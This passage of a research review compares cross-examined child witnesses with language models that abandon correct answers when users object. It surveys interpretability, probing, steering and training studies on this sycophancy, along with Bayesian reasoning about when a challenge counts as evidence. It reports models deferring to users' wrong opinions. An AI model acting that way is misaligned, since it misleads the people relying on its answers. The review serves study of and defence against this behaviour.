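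Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used a related technique that shows which answer a model would give if its processing stopped at a given layer. They added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven small models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, a preference for the correct answer normally developed in the later layers. With the wrong opinion added, that preference never became strong, and from about layer 19 the model favoured the user's answer.

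The technique detects an answer only once it is in a form ready for output, so this result does not show that the correct answer had disappeared. Wang and colleagues also replaced some of the model's activity with its activity on the same question without the opinion, which reduced agreement with the user by 36%. However, they did this in the last of Llama's 32 layers, where the replacement may do little more than overwrite the final answer.

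Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the opinion's influence earlier in the process by studying attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the outcome around layer 12, several layers before the model retrieved an answer. The researchers selected questions on which the model always followed the wrong opinion, then replaced the output of four early heads with their output from the same question without the opinion. After this change, the model followed the opinion in only 13.5% of cases.

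The model could evidently still find the correct answer once the researchers blocked the signal from the user. The heads that carry the opinion were already present in the version of Llama that had only been pre-trained, but the ten strongest had more than twice as much effect in the finished version. This fits the evidence that later training strengthens an existing tendency.

Chen and colleagues found that a largely different set of heads became important when the user made an empty challenge, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Several of these heads strongly encoded the correct answer while the model was abandoning it. The researchers think these heads suppress the original answer.

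That interpretation is plausible, but the heads could instead have been encoding what the model had said before, whether or not it was true. The experiment included only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and its first answer was still visible in the conversation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with wrong first answers. Only two of the three models had enough cases for the original analysis.

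Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compared a model's activity when it agreed with a user's false claim and when it agreed with a true one, using only facts the model knew. In the early layers, the two kinds of agreement looked almost identical. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, a simple measure separated them almost perfectly, even though the model repeated the user's answer in both cases. The model apparently retained some information about whether the user was right.

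### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activity, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany the truth rather than the truth itself. For example, a model's correct first answers are often the ones it will keep when challenged, so a probe that seems to detect correctness could instead be detecting whether the model will keep its answer.

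Tran found evidence of this by training a probe to tell whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were right or wrong, then applying it unchanged as the conversation continued. The probe's score rose when the model switched to a correct answer, as it should, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong one. This happened on 79 of 80 different questions that the model kept getting wrong. On this model, the probe was tracking the answer that the model kept rather than the correct one.

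The probe also became less accurate under pressure. Before the user's second message, it scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 85% of the time. After the user argued for a wrong answer, this fell to 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The result held on questions the probe had not been trained on, and Llama-3-8B gave similar results. The result did not hold on such questions for four other models. Tran's experiment doesn't show that every probe has this weakness, but a probe that works on first answers needs testing again after a challenge before anyone treats it as a record of the model's knowledge.

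### Can giving way be foreseen?

Before the user challenged a model's correct answers, Lee tried to predict which ones it would abandon. The simplest predictor was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its chosen option. Given one abandoned and one kept answer, picked at random from Qwen3-4B's long replies, Lee could identify the abandoned one about 80% of the time by choosing the one with lower confidence. Adding a probe of the model's internal activity raised this to 84%. The gain was similar with short replies and in one experiment with OLMo-2, but Lee found none in the smallest experiment, which had only 58 abandoned answers to learn from.

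High confidence offers limited protection. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it was most confident about, not much lower than its overall rate of 13.6%, presumably because it was at least 90% confident about most of its correct answers.

Users can't usually see these probabilities, and the confidence a model expresses in words is a poor substitute. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was higher for a right first answer than for a wrong one only 56% of the time, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer was higher for the right one 85% of the time.

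Lee also asked whether abandoning a right answer and correcting a wrong one have the same internal cause. When replies were short, a probe trained only on wrong answers, to distinguish those the model kept from those it corrected, could also predict which right answers the model would abandon. When the model had room to reason, the probe did not improve on predictions from the model's confidence alone. A general readiness to change answers may therefore explain much of the behavior in short replies, while the reasoning itself may matter more in longer ones.

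### Instructions and steering

The easiest remedy to try is telling a model not to give way. Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but the instruction had no measurable effect. The abandonment rate was 7.9% without it and 7.3% with it, and the correction rate was 13.4% without it and 14.2% with it.

Instructions made the models that Shapira and colleagues tested less willing to accept suggestions from users, but also less willing to accept them from credible sources. Similarly, models that adopted users' suggestions less often also adopted those of credible sources less often. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time.

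Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but on half of the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct. A model that accepted every correct suggestion and no wrong ones would therefore have accepted 50% of all suggestions. If the published averages weight both halves equally, Opus 5 rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

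Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Lee calculated the average difference between Qwen3-4B's activity when it kept a right answer and when it abandoned one, then added that difference as the model responded to a challenge. The rate at which the model abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to 0, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

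Steering did not change accuracy. If 66 of every 100 first answers were right, as in Lee's main experiment with this model, the unsteered model would lose about four right answers and correct about five errors, while the steered model would lose none and correct fewer than one. Steering had made the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. In Qwen3-8B it reduced abandonment only from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, and in OLMo-2 it worked no better than adding a random pattern.

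Lee tested the Qwen models without letting them reason before their second answer. Abandonment and correction seem most closely linked under that condition, so the result may be too pessimistic for models that can reason first.

Switching off the heads that carry a user's opinion may have a similar drawback. Chen and colleagues found that this removed most of Llama's agreement with wrong opinions and barely reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions. But they tested only wrong opinions, and with these heads off, a model could also miss a correct suggestion. The same treatment might not help when a user only asks whether the model is sure, because such an empty challenge relies on largely different heads.

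Vennemeyer and colleagues had more success in changing one behaviour at a time. In Qwen3-30B, steering changed the rate of agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while its largest effect on genuine agreement or praise averaged 1.0. However, most of these experiments increased sycophancy, because the model already almost never agreed with false claims about such simple facts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that internal patterns also differ between models, with those for sycophancy about facts and about opinions more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-3-12B.

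The contrast with Lee's result probably has to do with what the models knew. Vennemeyer and colleagues used facts that the model could state correctly, so its activity could reflect whether the user was right. When a model's first answer is wrong, it may have no information about whether the user is right, and it needs to be able to tell when its own answer is right to resist only the mistaken challenges.

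In another experiment, Lee steered Qwen3-4B to keep its answer only when an internal signal suggested that the answer was correct. This improved accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. But steering based on the answer key, which no real system would have, improved it by 6.9 points.

### Training a model to respond to good reasons

Training can teach a model both to resist weak challenges and to accept good evidence. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) introduced a method that trains models on examples of resisting bad persuasion and examples of accepting good persuasion. Models trained on only one kind of example became worse at the other skill, and only the mixture consistently improved both.

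In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave this approach a harder test with four small models. They challenged each model's correct answers by suggesting a wrong one and asking "Are you sure?". When a model's first answer was wrong, they instead gave it a reference note with relevant evidence. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to resist the challenges, accept the evidence, or do both. The table shows how the results for Llama-3.1-8B changed, in percentage points.

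| Type of question | Trained to resist: right answers abandoned | Trained to resist: errors corrected with evidence | Trained to do both: right answers abandoned | Trained to do both: errors corrected with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Lesser-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

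Training the model only to resist challenges always made it abandon fewer correct answers, but the effect on its use of evidence varied greatly. On lesser-known facts, the model became better at using evidence. On fact-checking questions, it had corrected about 80% of its errors when shown the evidence before this training, and it lost most of that ability. Training it both to resist challenges and to use evidence avoided this loss, but made it abandon more correct answers in mathematics.

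Across the four models and four types of question, the combined training failed to improve both abilities in seven of 16 cases. Qwen3-8B was the hardest to improve. It had abandoned only 17.1% of its correct answers on average before training, and training it to resist increased that rate on all four types of question.

A reference note is a much better reason to change an answer than a user's doubt, so Ma and colleagues' figures are not correction rates in the sense used for the children or for Lee's experiments. They may matter more in practice, since a model should ignore unsupported objections and accept good evidence. How much a developer should give up to make a model more resistant depends on how often users bring evidence and how often they only object.

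*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that trains the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The method raised accuracy under misleading pressure by 31.9 to 46.4 percentage points in three older models, while prompting the models to check their answers raised it by only 1.6 to 3.6 points. The larger gains don't by themselves show that a model has learned to tell good reasons from bad, because a model that never changed a right answer would also do well under misleading pressure.

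Developers could also try to prevent the habit of giving way from forming by choosing different models to write the preference data. Removing bad examples seems less promising. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that appeared to encourage sycophancy, but this had little effect because the tendency was spread across the collection. Swapping the labels on the Qwen pairs almost stopped the model from giving way, but it also rewarded replies from a much weaker model. The researchers tested only questions that the models had first answered correctly, so the model that gave way 0.6% of the time may have become equally unwilling to correct its mistakes.

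## How alike are a challenged witness and a challenged language model?

An honest witness or language model should change an answer when another answer becomes more likely to be right. A challenge can make another answer more likely to be right only if the challenger disputes wrong answers more often than right ones.

### When is a challenge evidence?

Suppose a source gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 90 are right. A challenger disputes 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, so 9 of the 15 disputed answers are right. A source that has these dispute rates should therefore lower its confidence in a disputed answer from 90% to 60%. It should still keep the answer, which remains more likely to be right than wrong.

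The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *a* be the source's confidence, *r* the chance that the challenger disputes a right answer, and *w* the chance that the challenger disputes a wrong one. After a challenge, the source's confidence should be

*ar*/(*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

If the challenger disputes everything, *r* and *w* are equal and the result is *a*, so a source that was 90% sure should stay 90% sure. On a yes-no question, such a source should switch only if the challenger is more than nine times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one. Switching on an open question may require stronger evidence, because an empty challenge does not favour any alternative. An answer with a 40% chance of being right is still the best available if no other answer reaches 40%.

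Repeating a challenge usually adds little evidence, because someone who has just disputed an answer will probably dispute it again whether or not it is right. The New Zealand interviewers asked up to ten questions about each answer and learned nothing new about the event between the first and the tenth. But if a second person with the same habits independently disputed the answer, the source's confidence should fall again, from 60% to 20%.

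A lawyer who has a duty to put the client's case disputes almost everything that contradicts it. Suppose lawyers challenge all the false accounts that contradict their case and 95% of the true ones. A witness who was 90% sure before being challenged should still be about 89.5% sure afterward, unless the lawyer produces evidence, such as a dated photograph. Children may not know that lawyers work this way. If they assume that adults dispute only what is wrong, they may change a correct answer because they have misjudged the questioner, even if they reason sensibly from that assumption.

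When experimenters challenge every answer, their challenges give no evidence about which answers are wrong, but the person or model being tested does not know that. A child contradicted four times in a row might begin to suspect it. The models that Lee and Tran tested could not have noticed the pattern, because each question began a new conversation.

Ordinary users fall in between, since a user who objects may have noticed a contradiction or may already know the answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) argues that a user who asks "Are you sure?" has some credibility and would be unlikely to ask again if they agreed.

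A test that challenges every answer may therefore penalise a habit that works well with informed users. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time on a set of yes-no questions and always switches when challenged. If its users dispute 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, then for every 100 questions it corrects 27 errors and loses 5.5 right answers, so its accuracy rises to 76.5%. In a test that disputes every answer, the same habit lowers its accuracy to 45%.

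Switching answers when challenged is harder to defend if the model is usually right. A model that starts with 90% of its answers right and always switches when challenged would lose 9 right answers and correct only 6 errors, even with the same well-informed users. It is also uncertain how often real users dispute right and wrong answers. Alnasser and colleagues, for example, describe their challenges as a controlled simulation, not a sample of what users write.

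Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a changed answer by the support available to the model at the time, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can happen to be true. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) offer a way to do this without an answer key. They ask a model for its initial probabilities, calculate the revised probability that Bayes' rule implies, and compare it with the one the model gives. They also compare the effect of the user's opinion with that of the same opinion from a third party.

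Atwell and colleagues applied the method to predictions about conversations and judgments about morality and cultural norms. They found that models shifted towards the user's opinion in ways the evidence did not explain. These shifts usually increased the error in models that already overreacted to evidence, but could reduce it in models that underreacted.

### How do models compare with an ideal reasoner?

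*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models depart from Bayes' rule when they receive advice. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, put 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities to Google's model Gemma 3 12B. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak.

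The researchers then told Gemma that another model had answered the same question. They gave this invented adviser one of six accuracy levels, from 50% to 100%. They also told Gemma that the adviser had chosen the same option or the opposite one, or did not reveal its choice. They showed Gemma its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the others. These variations made 36 conditions, and Gemma answered every question in each.

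The researchers measured Gemma's confidence as the probability it assigned to each option, adjusted to match how often it was right. They compared its final confidence with that of an ideal reasoner who applied Bayes' rule to Gemma's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. For example, if Gemma was 75% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, its confidence should have fallen to about 56%. With two options, an ideal reasoner switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's initial confidence.

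Gemma switched much more readily than that when it could not see its first answer. When an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, Gemma abandoned most of the answers it had held with less than about 77% confidence, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss and should have had no influence. The threshold rose to 92% for advisers with 60% accuracy and 96% for those with 70%. Random variation cannot explain this, because the published averages imply that Gemma changed at most about 13% of its answers when the adviser's choice was withheld.

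The table gives results for four models. The last two columns show how far each model's confidence moved when its first answer was hidden, as a multiple of the ideal movement.

| Model | Answers changed after opposing advice, first answer hidden | Answers changed after opposing advice, first answer shown | Reaction to opposing advice (ideal = 1) | Reaction to supporting advice (ideal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
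| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not available | Not available |

Kumaran and colleagues found that all the models for which they could obtain probabilities overreacted to opposing advice but reacted almost correctly to supporting advice. They argue that sycophancy alone does not explain this, because a model that simply deferred to others should also overreact to supporting advice. They suggest that training on human preferences may still contribute to the overreaction.

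Both Gemma models and o1-preview were much less likely to switch when their own answers were visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma 3 12B that the visible answer came from a different model, so the model was favouring its own answer and not just any visible answer.

The condition with the answer shown is closer to an ordinary conversation, where the model's first reply stays visible. The two tendencies partly cancelled out in this condition. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer averaged about 9 percentage points above the ideal, Gemma 3 27B's was almost exactly right, and GPT-4o's was 25 points too low. The study therefore does not show that every model yields too easily in conversation.

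The advice in the experiment included an answer and a stated accuracy, whereas a user who asks "Are you sure?" gives neither. The models are also several generations old.

In calmer conditions than a trial, people tend to make the opposite mistake and change their answers too little. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) summarises research in which people often only partly revised their first judgments after receiving advice. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment much like that of Kumaran and colleagues. Participants made a simple perceptual judgment, rated their confidence, saw a virtual adviser's opinion, and then answered again. Similar experiments could test whether a cross-examiner's challenge affects people differently from ordinary advice, but the advisers in this one gave opinions without arguing.

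Researchers can hide a model's first answer from it. They can't do this with a person, but they can remind the person of the answer. In Jack and Zajac's experiment, hearing a recording of the first interview did not reduce the number of changes people made when challenged. Gemma changed less than half as many answers when it could see its first answer as when the answer was hidden, while GPT-4o changed nearly as many. In this respect, GPT-4o was more like the human participants than Gemma was.

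### Comparing witnesses and models point by point

The table compares witnesses and models on five points and shows where researchers have measurements.

| Point | Witnesses | Language models | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the challenge | Cross-examination scripts combine a reason, an implied answer and an empty challenge | Experiments test empty challenges and supplied answers separately | One side (models) |
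| Confidence | Adults more often change answers they are unsure of | Models do too | Both sides |
| Recovery when asked afresh | Most of the children's changes had disappeared a week later | A new conversation should restore the first answer, but Tran tested only persistent errors | One side (witnesses) |
| Social fear or trained habit | Anxiety is associated with worse performance | Hiding the answer from the user makes little difference | Both sides, by different methods |
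| Cost of changing | A change can end an unpleasant exchange but damage the case | A model faces neither consequence | Neither side |

The New Zealand scripts included a reason and implied the opposite answer, so they were not empty challenges. The closest equivalent for a model is a user who says an answer is wrong and suggests another, which Tran found has a very different effect from an empty challenge. It would therefore be misleading to compare the 43% of correct answers that 9- and 10-year-olds abandoned with a model's abandonment rate after "Are you sure?". The children's script included that question, but the published figures cover the whole series.

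The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures people's responses to leading questions and to general criticism separately, but it does not show whether the changed answers were right or wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that established sycophancy tests for language models each use a fixed form of challenge, and that some name an alternative answer while others do not. Their percentages are therefore hard to compare even with each other.

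The best-supported similarity is the role of confidence. Adults in the Warwick experiments were more likely to change answers they had rated as uncertain, and Lee could partly predict from a model's initial confidence which answers it would abandon. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) cites another experiment in which models conformed to a group more often when they were unsure of their first answers.

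The two kinds of confidence are not equivalent, however, because the adults reported how sure they felt, whereas Lee and Kumaran's team used the probabilities that models assigned to their answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that these probabilities track whether an answer is correct, while the confidence a model states more closely tracks its readiness to commit to the answer. A fairer comparison would use stated confidence for both people and models. For children, the nearest evidence is teachers' ratings of their self-esteem, which do not show how sure a child was of a particular answer.

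Recovery after a challenge looks similar in witnesses and models but means different things. A child who returned to the first answer a week later still remembered the event after being challenged. A model in a new conversation normally has no record of the challenge, so it has nothing to recover from. Tran's test of new conversations covered only answers that were wrong from the start, so it gives no recovery rate for right answers that a model abandoned.

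A neutral question later in the same conversation, after the user had stopped objecting, would be closer to the children's last interview. The earlier challenge would still be part of the conversation, much as a child questioned again in court still remembers the lawyer. If the model then returned to its first answer, we would learn more about the effect of the challenge than we could from a new conversation.

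Children may plausibly give way because they fear disapproval. Anxiety predicted how children performed in one of the London experiments, and unassertive children in New Zealand did particularly badly. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) points out that models in such experiments face no social evaluation or interpersonal consequences. It suggests that the models have learned to treat certain sources as strong evidence, or to comply with cues that call for deference.

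The experiments by Shapira and colleagues support this interpretation. Whether the user would see the models' answers had little effect, and the models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. In two small open models, the researchers removed 1,000 of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to deference towards users. This made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources too.

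The source of a claim still matters to some extent. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's own than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. A friend's guess is no worse as evidence than the user's, so the models seemed to defer somewhat more to the user. Training could produce this deference even if the models have nothing like fear.

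*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that models respond to more than information. They also show normative conformity, it argues, which in people means going along with others to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. It notes that few experiments with models have varied the conditions that should strengthen this conformity, such as answering in public or expecting the relationship to continue. The cross-examination experiments with children did not compare public and private answers either.

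The consequences of changing an answer are the least understood part of the comparison. In the London experiment, the barrister ended a challenge as soon as the child gave way, so agreeing brought immediate relief. In a trial, the same concession could weaken the case or make the child seem unreliable. A model does not suffer through a long argument or lose a case. Its training may have rewarded agreement, which would help explain the habit, but that reward came before the conversation. Researchers could vary the consequences for people by changing whether a concession ends the questioning, but none of these experiments did so.

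### Has anyone compared people and models directly?

Few researchers seem to have compared challenged witnesses with challenged models, although a wider search might find more. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* briefly compares models that change their answers after "Are you sure?" to people, especially young children, who alter their memories to match other people's suggestions. The New Zealand evidence suggests that this overstates what happens to children under cross-examination, since most of them apparently still had the memory. The paper is also about another subject and does not test the comparison.

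Other studies draw on research about people but do not put the same questions to people and models. Alnasser and colleagues based their six types of challenge on studies of how people disagree in conversation, but tested only models. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) comes closer to courtroom questioning by having a language model play a witness. Open questions produced answers about 108 words longer than high-pressure questions did, and the simulated witness also hedged more. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the witness abandoned correct answers.

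Researchers have also adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s for language models. Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after other participants, who were secretly working with him, had all given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that people conformed in about 32% of these trials, and uses this figure as a benchmark for models. The models saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then had to answer without reasoning. Because the people and the models faced different tasks, a similar rate would not show that they conformed for the same reason.

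*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reasons somewhat easier to separate. A model fills in a missing word several times alone, then again after seeing other participants' choices. If it adopts a word it already considered plausible, the group may simply have resolved the model's uncertainty. Adopting a word it never chose alone is closer to what Asch studied. The paper labels its results by this distinction but does not claim that a model feels social pressure.

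At least one study has directly compared how people and language models revise beliefs in general. Qiu and co-workers, cited by Atwell and colleagues, found that models departed further from Bayes' rule than people did. That finding concerns the use of new evidence, so it does not show whether people or models would change their answers more often when a challenge contains no evidence.

The closest experiment to giving people and models the same challenges concerns opinions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the post's author and the other had not. Eight models then played the author and judged whether each reply had changed their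 view.

The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. GLM-4.7 erred more often by rejecting arguments that had persuaded the post's author, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite erred more often by accepting arguments that had not. Replies that introduced new material persuaded people more easily, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

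This is a reason to doubt that models can stand in for people in research on persuasion. It is weaker evidence about witnesses, because the models were playing someone else and judging opinions, most of which can't be marked right or wrong. Unlike a child giving evidence, the forum's users had also invited others to try to change their minds.
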